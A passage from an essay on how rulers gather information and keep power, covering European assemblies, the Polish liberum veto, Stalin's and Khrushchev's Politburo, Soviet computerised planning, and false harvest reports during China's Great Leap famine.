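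*State Formation, Regime Change, and Economic Development* (Møller 2017) reports Stasavage's results. Assemblies in the smallest quarter of states met more than once every two years on average, while those in the largest quarter met less than once every three years. Larger states were also less likely to have an assembly, and their assemblies were less likely to oversee spending, a power that existed in only eight of the 24 states. Size made no difference to whether assemblies could veto taxes. The results account for population and the threat of war, and they hold when Stasavage leaves out the city-states, whose merchants might have wanted frequent meetings for other reasons.

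He then used the same model to predict how often regional assemblies in France met. It did reasonably well for eleven of thirteen regions, but the assemblies of Normandy and Brittany met much more often than it predicted for regions of their size.

The result on tax vetoes is the most convincing part of the study, because if large states had simply had stronger kings, their assemblies should have been weaker in every respect. But the data are less reliable than the statistics suggest. Stasavage had to infer what each assembly did from other historians' books, and he told Novak and Slauter that for some states this was closer to educated guesswork.

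Bologna Pavlik and Young cite another explanation for why some assemblies were active, which is that only a fairly strong king could get the nobles to come to parliament. *Power over the most Powerful* objects that historians notice consent in England because it took place in one building. The French negotiated too, in at least 25 local assemblies that handled taxation until the Revolution. This fits Stasavage's account of travel costs, since the French met where they could reach each other. But it also means that a shortage of national meetings does not prove that a king could do as he liked. *Power over the most Powerful* also points out that Henry VIII took the English monasteries' land with Parliament's help, whereas the Ottoman sultan Selim II gave up a similar plan in 1568 when the monks of Mount Athos threatened to sell up and leave.

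Distance also can't explain changes over time. Van Zanden, Buringh and Bosker report in *The rise and decline of European parliaments, 1188–1789* that parliaments lost influence in southern and central Europe after 1500 and gained it in Britain and the Netherlands. Travel did not become harder in Spain during those centuries. If the difficulty of travel was a major obstacle, the railway and the telegraph should have allowed assemblies in large countries to meet more often and do more. Stasavage suggested this to Novak and Slauter as a research topic, and his own data end too early to test it.

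### One deputy's veto

The Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth was one of the largest states in Europe, yet its parliament, the Sejm, met regularly, by law at least once every two years. Its weakness was that the deputies, who were nobles, held that a decision needed everyone's agreement because all nobles were equal in law. In 1652 the deputy Władysław Siciński objected to prolonging the session and left. The others accepted his right to do so, and because the acts of a session had to pass together or not at all, the Sejm broke up without passing any laws. This right became known as the liberum veto, or free veto.

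The Sejm had about 170 deputies. Suppose each has a 1% chance of using the veto, independently of the others. The chance that nobody does is 0.99^170, or about 18%. Even if each deputy's chance is only 0.1%, the Sejm fails about one time in six. Under majority voting, a few objectors would hardly matter, because it would take 85 to stop a law.

Roughly a third of the Sejms between 1573 and 1763 passed no laws, mostly because of the veto. In the thirty-year reign of Augustus III, which ended in 1763, only one Sejm passed any. Great landowners broke up sessions through deputies who depended on them. Foreign governments also broke up sessions, and needed to bribe only one deputy to do it.

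Poland's neighbours may have done more damage than the veto. Russia and Prussia agreed in 1764 to preserve the veto, and two years later they stopped an attempt to limit it. In 1768 the Sejm confirmed it while Russian troops were in Warsaw and the Russian ambassador was holding several of its opponents prisoner. Polish nobles could also get round the veto by forming a league called a confederation, under which the Sejm voted by majority. A confederated Sejm voted in 1788 to increase the army to 100,000 men, several times its existing size, and in 1791 it abolished the veto. Russia invaded the following year, and by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided up the whole country.

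The Commonwealth fell to foreign armies after it had abolished the veto. But the veto had made foreign interference easy for more than a century and had helped keep the army too small to resist. A telegraph would have made little difference, because it would have sped up instructions both to the deputies and to the ambassadors who were bribing them.

### Seven men in one city

When Lenin died in January 1924, the Politburo, a small committee of Communist Party leaders, made the Soviet Union's most important decisions. By that summer it had seven full members, who worked in Moscow, met about once a week and could telephone each other at any time. Twelve years later one of them, Joseph Stalin, had begun to have the others killed, so a committee can fail even when distance is no obstacle.

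*Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes* (Svolik 2009) argues that a dictator needs allies and promises them a share of power, but can use his position to gain power at their expense. No court can stop him, so the allies can only threaten to remove him. Svolik calls a dictatorship "contested" while that threat is serious and "established" once the dictator is too strong for them to threaten.

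Boix and Svolik (2009) developed a related model in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*. In such a model, a government might need the support of people who control 60% of a country's power, counting soldiers, offices, money and local influence. The ruler holds part of that power himself.

| Ruler's own share | Share he needs from allies | Can the rest govern without him? |
|---|---|---|
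| 25% | 35% | Yes, they hold 75% |
| 45% | 15% | No, they hold only 55% |
| 65% | None | No, they hold only 35% |

Once the ruler has more than 40%, nobody can form a government without him, though he still needs allies. His allies may lose the ability to replace him well before he stops needing their help.

The allies also find it hard to tell whether he is keeping his side of the bargain. In the model, they receive nothing when a crisis leaves nothing to share or when he keeps everything for himself. Suppose one year in five is a crisis, and he cheats in a tenth of the other years. Over a century, the allies would receive nothing in 28 years, 20 because of a crisis and 8 because he cheated. If they rebelled every time, about seven in ten of their rebellions would come in years when he had not cheated.

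Even allies who are sure that he has cheated may not act. A revolt needs a certain share of them, *q*, to join. Each ally has to judge privately what a challenger would offer, because discussing it openly is dangerous. An ally who is just undecided can't tell whether the others are keener than she is, so for her any turnout is equally likely, and the chance that the revolt fails is *q*. Write *b* for what the ruler pays a loyal ally, *r* for the punishment after a failed revolt and *T* for the challenger's reward, which in the model she receives even if the revolt fails. Staying loyal is worth *qb* to her, because she loses everything if the ruler falls. Joining is worth *T* − *qr*. She is undecided when these are equal, so she joins only if the offer looks better than

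*T* = *q*(*b* + *r*)

In one example, a challenger needs half the allies to join him. If the ruler pays 1 and the punishment is 3, the challenger has to offer more than 2. If the punishment rises to 9, he has to offer more than 5, or more than 4.5 if the ruler pays his allies nothing. A ruler who punishes harshly enough can therefore cheat his allies openly and be fairly safe.

Boix and Svolik argue that regular meetings with fixed rules help a ruler's allies detect whether he is breaking their agreement. Allies who see the accounts and hear the reports have fewer reasons to suspect an honest ruler, and if he stops calling meetings, they have a warning. But meetings are useful only while the allies could still overthrow him. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) likewise hold that sharing power requires a way to enforce the arrangement as well as a division of the spoils.

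Between 80% and 90% of dictatorships from 1950 to 1990 had at least one political party. Boix and Svolik found that leaders who governed through institutions such as parties and legislatures stayed in power longer and survived economic downturns better. This fits the theory, though secure rulers may also have been more willing to allow them.

### How Stalin's colleagues lost control of him

Stalin became the party's general secretary in 1922. His office appointed thousands of party officials, work that his colleagues considered dull. The local officials among them influenced the choice of delegates to party congresses, the congresses elected the Central Committee, and the Central Committee elected the Politburo. The historian Robert Daniels called this a "circular flow of power". Stalin's growing power was hard to detect because no single appointment looked like a breach of the agreement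 to rule together.

But secrecy explains only part of Stalin's rise, because Lenin had noticed what was happening. In notes he dictated in the winter of 1922–23, he warned that Stalin had gathered enormous power and advised the party to replace him. Party leaders heard the notes in May 1924 and kept Stalin in his post. Two of them, Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev, defended him because they feared Leon Trotsky more. By the end of 1925 they had changed their minds, and Kamenev told a party congress that Stalin should not be its leader. The delegates shouted him down. Nikolai Bukharin sided with Stalin against them, then fell out with him in 1928.

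Bukharin went secretly to see Kamenev that July and told him how frightened he was. Kamenev's notes of the conversation leaked, and Stalin used them as evidence that Bukharin was plotting. The party had banned organised factions in 1921, so even looking for allies was an offence. By the end of 1930 Stalin's supporters filled the Politburo. It met only a few times a year by the late 1930s, as the theory predicts for a ruler whose allies can no longer threaten him. Of the six men who sat on the Politburo with Stalin in the summer of 1924, four were shot, Mikhail Tomsky killed himself, and a Soviet agent murdered Trotsky in Mexico.

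An agreement to stand by each other would have helped Stalin's rivals more than better information. Each of them had a chance to resist him while he was weaker but preferred to use him against someone else.

### Removing Khrushchev

After Stalin's death in 1953, his successors arrested and shot the security chief, Lavrenty Beria, whom they all feared, and went back to meeting regularly. In June 1957 a majority of the Politburo, then called the Presidium, voted to remove Nikita Khrushchev as party leader. He replied that only the Central Committee could dismiss him. His defence minister, Georgy Zhukov, sent military aircraft to fetch its members from across the country. Their quick arrival was decisive, because they overruled the Presidium and kept Khrushchev as leader.

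Khrushchev demoted the losers instead of having them shot. He sent Vyacheslav Molotov to Mongolia as ambassador and put Georgy Malenkov in charge of a power station. In Boix and Svolik's model, this lowered *r*, the penalty for a failed revolt. He also made enemies of the local party secretaries who had saved him in 1957. In 1962 he split the party's regional organisations into industrial and agricultural halves, which took away half the authority of many secretaries, and new party rules required regular turnover in their committees.

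Leonid Brezhnev and others spent months in 1964 sounding out Central Committee members one by one, and won over the head of the KGB, the security service. A former bodyguard warned Khrushchev's son of the plot, and Khrushchev asked a colleague to look into it but left for his holiday on the Black Sea anyway. On 12 October the plotters telephoned to call him back to Moscow. The Presidium criticised him for two days, and this time no one flew in supporters. He resigned on 14 October, and the Central Committee approved the decision the same day.

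The new leaders agreed that no one should again be both party leader and head of the government, as Khrushchev had been. Brezhnev led the party and promised officials that their jobs were safe, which gave them little reason to remove him. He stayed in office until he died in 1982, when the Politburo's full members were about 70 years old on average.

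## Soviet central planning and the computer

The officials who removed Khrushchev took over an economy that Moscow tried to run in detail. Qing emperors had left farms and workshops to their owners, but the Soviet state owned nearly every factory and decided what each one made and where it got its materials. Stalin and his allies built this system between 1929 and the mid-1930s, as Gregory recounts in *The Political Economy of Stalinism*. Soviet scientists later hoped that computers would make it work, and AI has revived that hope.

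### How planners drew up a plan

On paper, the work went in rounds. The Politburo set priorities, such as more steel or more tanks. Gosplan, the state planning commission, turned these into provisional targets, and the ministries, each in charge of a branch of industry, divided the targets among their enterprises. The enterprises replied with lists of the materials they would need. Gosplan then drew up a material balance for each important product, a sheet that set the expected supply against the expected uses:

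opening stocks + output + imports = use by industry + construction + household use + exports + closing stocks

If uses exceeded supply, planners raised an output target, ordered imports or cut somebody's allocation. They then sent the new figures back down for another round.

Gosplan could draw up balances for only a small share of Soviet products. Gregory and Harrison (2005), in *Allocation under Dictatorship*, survey what historians found when the Soviet archives opened. In the early 1930s, Gosplan's most comprehensive balances covered 30 raw materials, eight energy sources and four types of machinery. By about 1980 it drew up roughly 2,000 balances, and the ministries and the state supply committee drew up thousands more. The economist Alec Nove, quoted in Shalizi's *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), put the number of different Soviet products in 1983 at 12 million,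 counting each type of ball bearing and each size of brown shoe separately. That is about 6,000 products for every Gosplan balance, so people lower down made most of the detailed choices.

The plans were also often provisional. Historians searching the ministries' files have found only one finished annual plan from Stalin's time, for light industry in 1939. All the others are labeled "draft" or "preliminary", and almost any superior could change them. In early 1933 the Politburo threw out a plan for distributing vehicles that its own transport committee had approved, and tripled Kazakhstan's share. Some large enterprises near Moscow told Gosplan that they had not seen an annual plan for years. One supply official said he gave 100 units to one branch and 90 to another, then swapped the amounts the next quarter to see what happened.

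Stalin did not want a final plan, because it would have limited what he could order later. But officials knew that he could reverse any decision, so they preferred to leave decisions to him. One Politburo meeting in March 1932 had 171 items on its agenda, and in 1934 Stalin spent 1,700 hours in official meetings, the equivalent of more than 200 working days. In September 1933 he complained that the paperwork was piling up to his chest and told his colleagues to decide for themselves. A few weeks later he scolded them for departing from his distribution of tractors.

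Soviet output still doubled between 1928 and 1937 and investment quadrupled, although this depended on keeping workers' consumption low. Gregory and Harrison note that planners did best in fields such as nuclear weapons and aircraft, where they could see what other countries were building and concentrate scarce money and attention.

### Too many quantities

Plans went wrong partly because every product depends on others. Suppose planners want 100 extra tonnes of steel for tractors. Making a tonne of steel takes a tonne of coal, and mining a tonne of coal uses up 0.2 tonnes of steel in rails and machinery.

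| Round | Steel target | Coal target | Steel needed for tractors and mines | Steel missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 120 | 20 |
| 2 | 120 | 120 | 124 | 4 |
| 3 | 124 | 124 | 124.8 | 0.8 |

The rounds converge on 125 tonnes, which is 100 ÷ (1 − 0.2). If the planners stop after the first round, they leave the mines 20 tonnes short of steel. The mines then dig less coal, and the steelworks miss their target too.

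Planners can balance two products in only three or four rounds. With 2,000 balances that each depend on 50 others, they would have to check 100,000 figures in every round, and they worked by hand for decades, as *Optimizing things in the USSR* describes. They usually ran out of time and covered the remaining shortages by cutting supplies to low-priority users, such as factories making consumer goods. This failure would occur even if every manager told the truth, and a computer can largely fix it.

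### Why managers hid capacity

Managers had good reasons to hide how much they could produce. Planners often set next year's target by adding a little to this year's output, which Russians called planning "from the achieved level". Economists call the result the ratchet effect, because good results raise the target and it does not come down again.

Suppose a factory can make 120 lorries a year and has a target of 100. Its manager gets a bonus of 10 for meeting the target and 1 more for each lorry above it. Planners set next year's target at this year's output plus 2, and they never lower a target.

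| Year | Hiding capacity: target | Output | Bonus | Going all out: target | Output | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 100 | 120 | 30 |
| 2 | 102 | 102 | 10 | 122 | 120 | 0 |
| 3 | 104 | 104 | 10 | 122 | 120 | 0 |
| 4 | 106 | 106 | 10 | 122 | 120 | 0 |
| 5 | 108 | 108 | 10 | 122 | 120 | 0 |
| Total | | 520 | 50 | | 600 | 30 |

The manager earns 20 more by hiding what the factory can do, and the state loses 80 lorries. He does better still if he hides capacity for four years and produces as much as he can in the fifth, just before he moves to another job. That earns him 62 and leaves his successor with an impossible target.

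A computer that updated the targets every week would only speed up the ratchet, because higher output would lead to a higher target sooner. Planners could prevent this by promising to leave the target at 100 for five years, but the manager would have to believe them. A Qing official who distrusted the emperor's promise of high pay was in the same position. Gregory and Harrison trace the lack of stable Soviet rules to Stalin's refusal to bind himself in advance, which spread down through the hierarchy.

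Managers also asked for more materials than they needed. A supply official in heavy industry found that some branches had fulfilled 102% of their plan with 40% of the supplies they had requested. The previous year's figures were 103% and 40%. Ministries did much the same with Gosplan, proposing modest targets while quietly setting tougher ones for their own enterprises.

Quantity targets encouraged poor quality. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2014) of *Red Plenty*, Francis Spufford's novel about Soviet planners, points out that a manager judged by the number of items produced would choose ten million defective ones over 9,999,999 excellent ones. In 1934 the managers of an aircraft factory were reprimanded for shoddy work and, days later, rewarded for fulfilling the plan.

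Stalin used Gosplan as a second source of information about production. He did not hold it responsible for output, so its staff had less reason to lie to him about it. But Gosplan had only about 900 specialists in the early 1930s, got most of its figures from the producers and could audit those figures only now and then. Its staff also took a risk by being honest. When Stalin purged Gosplan in 1929, its specialists joked that they would rather stand up for high growth rates than sit in jail for low ones.

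Giving managers more freedom did not solve the problem either. At the end of 1932 Sergo Ordzhonikidze, the minister of heavy industry, cancelled the central plans for supplying equipment to the iron, steel, coal and oil industries, and told buyers and sellers to deal with each other directly. The buyers had little reason to save money, so they ordered far more than they needed. The sellers had no instructions for choosing among the orders and could be prosecuted for refusing one. The following spring, the Politburo had the keenest reformers dismissed.

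### Glushkov's network

Soviet scientists thought better calculation could solve problems that administrators could not. In 1939 the mathematician Leonid Kantorovich invented linear programming, a method for finding the best use of limited resources, while working on a problem for a plywood trust. By the late 1950s the country also had computers. In 1959 Anatoly Kitov, an army engineer, proposed linking machines in large factories and government agencies into one management system, but Khrushchev never backed him, according to *A lost cyber utopia* (2020). Kitov had also wanted civilians to share the army's computers, and he lost his post and party membership.

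Viktor Glushkov, who directed a cybernetics institute in Kiev, took up the idea in 1962. His project became known as OGAS, the All-State Automated System. He planned a main computer centre in Moscow, about 200 regional centres and as many as 20,000 local ones in factories and offices. CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet* explains that the state would still have made decisions by plan rather than market prices, but computer models would have predicted imbalances. Glushkov expected the system to save five times its cost over fifteen years, P2P Foundation's *OGAS* reports.

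Glushkov presented the project to the Politburo on 1 October 1970. Brezhnev and the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, were away. The Central Statistical Administration was going to run the network, and the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, saw this as a threat to his ministry. By Glushkov's later account, Garbuzov argued for something simpler and praised a poultry farm near Minsk that used computers to control the lights and music for its hens. The Politburo refused to fund the network, and the following year's party congress endorsed only local information systems. Ministries kept buying their own computers, many of which could not exchange data with each other.

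*How Not to Network a Nation* (Peters 2016) blames the failure of OGAS on unregulated competition between self-interested institutions. It contrasts OGAS with ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, which American researchers built with steady government funding and considerable cooperation. The historian Slava Gerovitch, quoted in *A lost cyber utopia*, thinks the difficulty went deeper, because the scientists wanted to reform the government with a tool whose uses the government itself defined. Ministries that padded their requests and hid spare capacity would have had an obvious reason to resist a network that exposed these practices, though the quarrel in 1970 was mainly about who would control the network.

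Technology mattered too, since Soviet computers had fallen behind American ones, and Times Higher Education's review of *How Not to Network a Nation* describes the proposed network as complex and rigid. ARPANET's success does not show that OGAS would have worked, because ARPANET linked just four research computers at the end of 1969 and did not manage anything. No Western government has built a network to run its whole economy. OGAS would have sped up the rounds of correction, but the factories would have sent it the same false figures.

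### From Mises to Lange's computer

Economists had argued since before the Russian Revolution about whether central planning could work in principle. In 1908 Enrico Barone showed that a socialist ministry of production would have to solve the same equations that a competitive market solves. Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that the ministry would have no way to solve them. If the state owns all the steel and cement, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market prices. Without those prices, planners cannot tell whether a canal that needs more cement costs society more than a railway that needs more steel.

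The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that planners could set prices themselves and correct them by trial and error. They would raise the price of steel if it ran short and lower it if it piled up. State managers would treat these prices as given and keep costs down. Hayek objected that the planners would still lack the local knowledge that people reveal by trading. In "The Computer and the Market", published in 1967, after his death, Lange wrote that an electronic computer could solve the equations "in less than a second". He now regarded the market as a slow, pre-electronic calculating machine, though he accepted that it might still be useful for problems too large for a computer.

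Most of this debate assumed a planning board of honest experts who wanted to make people better off. Gregory and Harrison found no such board in the archives. Stalin cared little about calculation and a great deal about punishing enemies and getting his orders carried out. Soviet history is therefore a poor test of whether Lange's scheme could work, since nobody tried it, but it is better evidence of how a dictator uses a planning board.

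### Whether computers are fast enough

Shalizi estimated how long it would take to find the best possible plan. For a plan with *n* quantities to choose, *m* constraints and an allowed error of *ε*, the number of steps that the best general methods for linear programming may need is proportional to

(*m* + *n*)^1.5 × *n*² × log(1/*ε*)

If the number of constraints grows in proportion to the number of quantities, *n*, computing time rises as *n*^3.5. He generously assumed that a desktop computer could handle 12 million products in one second. But planners need to distinguish a winter coat in Smolensk from one in Moscow to know what to transport. With 1,000 locations there are 12 billion quantities, and the calculation takes 1,000^3.5, or about 32 billion, times as long, which is roughly a thousand years. Accepting a slightly worse plan saves little time, because computing time depends only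 on the logarithm of the permitted error. No known method makes it easier to calculate prices instead of quantities, as Lange's board would have done.

Producing one such plan a year would require a computer a thousand times faster. Computers would reach that speed in about twenty years if their speed doubled every two years. A government could also buy thousands of machines, although it is hard to divide one large calculation efficiently among them. Fixed costs are a worse obstacle. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs nearly as much half empty as full, but linear programming assumes that costs rise in proportion to output. No known method solves all problems with fixed costs quickly. But fixed costs also cause trouble for markets, where they lead to monopolies.

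Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell argued in *Towards a New Socialism* (1993) that planners can settle for a plan that balances. Each product uses only a small fraction of all the others directly, so a computer can repeat the rounds in the steel and coal example until the shortages disappear. If each of 12 million products uses 200 others and the computer runs 20 rounds, it must do 48 billion multiplications, which would take an ordinary computer today about a minute. With 1,000 locations, the total rises to 48 trillion, which a large data centre could easily do.

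Such a plan has no shortages on paper, but it may still waste a lot because it takes the way of making each product as given instead of looking for a cheaper one. Real markets are wasteful too, so it is fairer to compare them with a balanced plan than with a perfect one. By that standard, a lack of computing power is no longer a strong objection to central planning. The data are harder to get. The calculation needs 200 figures on what each of 12 million products requires, or 2.4 billion in total, before counting locations, and somebody has to keep them up to date. *Optimizing things in the USSR* mentions a researcher who spent 90% of his time cleaning data and 10% on modelling.

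### What better computers leave unsolved

AI could help with some of this. It could read invoices and complaints as well as tables, and could have flagged the branches that kept meeting their targets with 40% of their supplies. If planners could work out a factory's true capacity from its machines and electricity use, its manager would find it much harder to hide 20 lorries. But he would still have little reason to improve the factory. Suppose a better layout would raise capacity from 120 to 130. If the planners noticed at once and raised the target to 130, he would do the extra work and earn the same bonus. He would have a reason to add capacity only if the planners made a promise about future targets that he believed.

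Steven Phelan and Nikolai Wenzel argued in 2023 that neither big data nor quantum computers would make central planning work, because some of the knowledge it needs is created only when people trade. A firm may not know the lowest price it would accept for an old lorry until somebody makes an offer, and records of past sales are little help in predicting demand for a product nobody has invented. Cockshott and Cottrell offer a partial answer, in which shops set prices that clear the shelves and planners increase output of whatever sells for more than the labour that went into it. Shalizi agrees that sales and stocks can guide producers as well as prices can. This approach works best for goods already on sale and gives less guidance about which new factory or invention to pay for. In a market, firms make rival guesses about such investments and risk their owners' money on them. Brynjolfsson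 and Hitzig expect AI to turn more local know-how into data that a centre can use, but this would help only with knowledge that somebody already has.

Planners also have to give the computer a goal. Kantorovich assumed a fixed mix of goods, such as three nappies for every towel, and maximised output in that ratio, but somebody still has to choose the ratio. Shalizi points out that nobody, including a dictator, has considered preferences over millions of goods. Citizens could vote on summaries of rival plans, but officials would then fill in the details, and people disagree about those too. Markets have a similar problem, since they give most weight to the wishes of the people with the most money. Aaron Benanav made a related case against optimisation in his 2025 "Beyond Capitalism" essays. He argued that no single measure can combine the several aims of investment, such as free time, good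 work and a healthy environment, so people have to settle priorities politically. Faster computers can show what people would give up under each choice, but they cannot resolve disagreements about which choice to make.

The economist Daron Acemoglu, writing in Diplomatic Courier in 2023, worried more about the power a central planner would hold than about whether it could do the calculations. His example was the famine that killed about five million people in Ukraine in the early 1930s. He argued that Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain as he could. Historians disagree about the earlier stages of the famine. R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft concluded that Soviet leaders had badly overestimated the 1932 harvest when they set the grain quotas, and a more accurate forecast might have lowered them. But by January 1933 Moscow had many reports of starvation, and Stalin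 ordered the police to stop peasants from leaving Ukraine in search of food.

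## The Great Leap Forward: a ruler misled by the reports he demanded

By January 1933 Stalin knew that Ukrainians were starving. It is less clear how much Mao Zedong knew when a larger famine killed at least 16 million people in the Chinese countryside between 1958 and 1961. Officials reported enormous harvests that did not exist, and the state took grain that villagers needed to survive. No market price could reveal the shortage, because the state had been the only legal buyer and seller of grain since 1953.

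In November 1957 Mao declared that China would overtake Britain within fifteen years. The Great Leap Forward, which began soon afterwards, moved millions of farm workers into industry and gathered the rest into communes of about 5,000 households. Mao made his prime minister confess to excessive caution, and several provincial leaders who shared that caution lost their posts, including Pan Fusheng, who led the party in Henan, a farming province in central China.

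### From a wheat field in Henan to Beijing

On 8 June 1958 a commune in Henan claimed a wheat harvest of about 15 tonnes per hectare. The Chinese average today is about six. Other communes claimed even more within days, and by September one in Guangdong was claiming 450 tonnes of rice per hectare. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016, preliminary draft) describes how officials competed to report these harvests, which were called "sputniks" after the Soviet satellite. Soviet managers had hidden how much they could produce to keep their targets low, but Chinese officials in 1958 exaggerated because Mao promoted enthusiasts.

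Each level of government passed its figures up to the next, and all 22 provinces for which Fan and colleagues have data overstated their harvests to Beijing. Jilin exaggerated its harvest by 13%, Sichuan by 100% and Shandong by 308%. Leaders in Beijing knew that some of the claims were false. In November Tan Zhenlin, the vice-premier responsible for agriculture, told Mao that the national harvest was 425 million tonnes after allowing for exaggeration, and at least 375 million. A later recalculation put it at 200 million. Applying the same discount to every province would not have corrected the figures. Halving them all would have put Jilin's harvest at 57% of its true size and Shandong's at twice its true size.

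Mao began to worry about what to do with the surplus and proposed sowing less grain. The area sown fell from 128 million hectares in 1958 to 116 million in 1959. The state also took more grain from a smaller harvest and exported more of it. In the table below, the first two rows come from *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015). The other two come from Fan and colleagues, whose death figures are at the low end of the range of estimates.

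| | 1958 | 1959 | 1960 | 1961 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grain harvest in 19 provinces (million tonnes) | 142 | 123 | 106 | 101 |
| Share the state took | 19% | 24% | 19% | 16% |
| Net grain exports (million tonnes) | 2.9 | 4.2 | 2.7 | Net imports |
| Deaths above normal (million) | About 1 | 4.1 | 10.1 | About 2 |

Local officials now had to deliver grain based on the false harvest figures they had reported. When they fell short, the party suspected peasants of hiding food, which some had done in earlier years. *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence* (Zhou Xun, 2016) quotes a report on a commune in Guangdong where a squad searched four villages for eleven days. The squad dug under walls and beds and took about 1.2 tonnes of grain, beans and other food, a third of it fennel. Villagers ate in communal kitchens and could not legally move away, so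 when a kitchen ran out they had almost nowhere else to find food.

In Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan, at least a million people died between October 1959 and April 1960. Local leaders concealed the deaths and stopped refugees from leaving. Xinyang was on the main railway line from Beijing to the south, but Mao did not receive a full report until October 1960. That was a year after the worst of the dying began, a longer delay than Roman emperors faced in getting news from Egypt.

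### How many people died

Estimates of the death toll rely mostly on censuses and on statistics that China released in the early 1980s. In 1981, the demographer Ansley Coale estimated 16.5 million deaths. Garnaut's *The Mass Line on a Massive Famine* (2014) reports that several other groups of demographers arrived at 27 to 30 million, and that the journalist Yang Jisheng, who also used party archives, endorsed a figure of 36 million. The historian Frank Dikötter gives at least 45 million in *Mao's Great Famine* (2010).

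In *Great Leap into Famine*, a review of Dikötter's book, Ó Gráda (2011) objects that Dikötter raised another historian's estimate of 32.5 million deaths by half. He also thinks Dikötter set the normal death rate too low, at 10 per thousand a year. China had about 650 million people, so raising the assumed normal rate by one per thousand removes 650,000 deaths a year from the famine's toll, or 2.6 million over four years.

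In 2013 a Chinese mathematician, Sun Jingxian, claimed that fewer than 2.5 million had died and that errors in registering migrants explained the rest of the missing people. Garnaut points out that a writer on Sun's side supplied census figures that are evidence against him. The 1964 census counted fewer people over 65 than the 1953 census had, which is hard to explain unless a great many old people had died.

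### Why productive regions suffered more

Meng and colleagues found that during China's famine, a province that grew 10% more grain per person had about 1.4% more deaths. Famines usually kill the most people where food is scarcest, and in ordinary years a Chinese province's death rate had no clear connection with how much grain it grew per person. Meng and colleagues did not trust harvest figures from the Leap, so they estimated each harvest from the weather, soil, land area and rural population. Using 1990 census data for 511 counties, they also found that fewer people born around the famine years had survived where conditions for growing grain were better.

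On average, villages had enough to eat. After the state took its share, the 1959 harvest left them 2,329 calories per person a day, while heavy work and healthy growth in children required 1,871. Ó Gráda warns that the margin was narrower if the official figures still contain exaggeration or include the husks. Even so, for the famine to be this severe, some places must have had much less than the average.

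Meng and colleagues blame the way the state set its quotas. Before the harvest, planners estimated how much each region would grow, subtracted an allowance for the villagers and claimed the rest. Officials often needed more than a year to verify a harvest, so the estimates relied on figures at least two years old. The food left in a region was therefore

actual harvest − (expected harvest − allowance) = allowance − (expected harvest − actual harvest)

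When the harvest fell short, the whole shortfall came out of the villagers' food. In an example from Meng and colleagues, two farming regions and a city each need 100 tonnes to survive. Harvests fall by 20% one year in five, and planners allow each region 134 tonnes.

| Tonnes of grain | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 |
| Bad harvest | 200 | 136 |
| Expected harvest | 240 | 163 |
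| Quota | 106 | 29 |
| Food left in a normal year | 144 | 141 |
| Food left in a bad year | 94 | 107 |

In a bad year the country still grows 336 tonnes, enough for everyone. But region A, which grows the most, goes hungry because its quota doesn't change and it loses more tonnes than the other regions when every harvest falls by the same percentage.

Meng and colleagues estimated how deaths rose as harvests fell further below expectations, then calculated how many people would have died if harvests had met expectations. From this calculation, which they call back-of-the-envelope, they attribute 32–43% of famine deaths to the quota system. That leaves more than half to other causes, such as the zeal of provincial leaders, to which an earlier study by James Kung and Shuo Chen attributed about 16%.

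Fan and colleagues doubt that the system was so rigid. When floods ruined the harvest in Hubei in 1954, Beijing cut the province's quota from 1.95 million tonnes to 1.5 million and sent it grain. From 1954 to 1962, procurement generally followed changes in the harvest, except in 1959 and 1960. Fan and colleagues conclude that Beijing could adjust the quotas but did not know that it needed to. Meng and colleagues see an advantage in fixed quotas, because an official has less to gain from lying if his report does not change what he owes. Fixed quotas still depend on past harvest figures, though, so exaggeration that auditors missed would have raised later quotas too.

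Ó Gráda reports that the famine was worst in China's poorest regions and where harvests fell most. This can be consistent with Meng and colleagues' result, since a province could grow plenty of grain per person and still be poor.

### The dictator's dilemma at Lushan

The economist Ronald Wintrobe described the dictator's dilemma in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). People who fear a dictator hide their discontent, so the more he frightens them, the less he can tell who really supports him. Wintrobe was writing mainly about loyalty, but fear distorts harvest reports in the same way.

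Suppose half of all harvests are bad, and officials always report good harvests truthfully. If they also admit to nine in ten bad harvests, a ruler who hears that the harvest was good can be 91% sure that it was. If fear makes them admit to only one in ten, he can be only 53% sure, which is barely better than guessing. Threatening officials who report bad harvests therefore gets him more reports of good harvests but makes those reports less reliable.

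In July 1959 party leaders met at Lushan, initially to correct some of the Great Leap's excesses. The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to Mao criticising the Leap's recklessness and the false harvest reports. Mao circulated the letter, denounced Peng and replaced him. A nationwide campaign against "right opportunists" then began, a few months before officials collected the autumn grain.

Meng and colleagues think that procurement might have been lower, and fewer people might have died, if the other leaders had believed Peng. But Fan and colleagues say his letter did not mention famine, and Ó Gráda thinks Peng was protesting mainly about the follies of the Leap. His punishment probably did more harm than the loss of his advice, because it showed every official in China the risk of questioning the figures.

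More accurate figures did exist. Xue Muqiao, who had run the national statistics bureau, advised its provincial directors to report whatever pleased their local leaders but to keep the true numbers in case Beijing asked. Local statisticians worked for the officials whose claims they should have checked, so Mao had no separate source of information like the Qing emperors' secret letters. He also cut meetings of the party's Standing Committee, its small inner leadership, from twice a week to six times a year, which gave his colleagues fewer chances to compare what they had heard.

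### Whether Beijing knew

Fan and colleagues tried to infer what officials knew from where they sent grain. The central government decided how much grain to take from each province, and provincial leaders decided how much to sell back to their own villages. By 1959 at the latest, provinces with worse famine were selling more back, so their leaders evidently knew about it. The central government did not begin to take less from the worst-hit provinces until 1961, so Fan and colleagues conclude that it had not known about the famine there.

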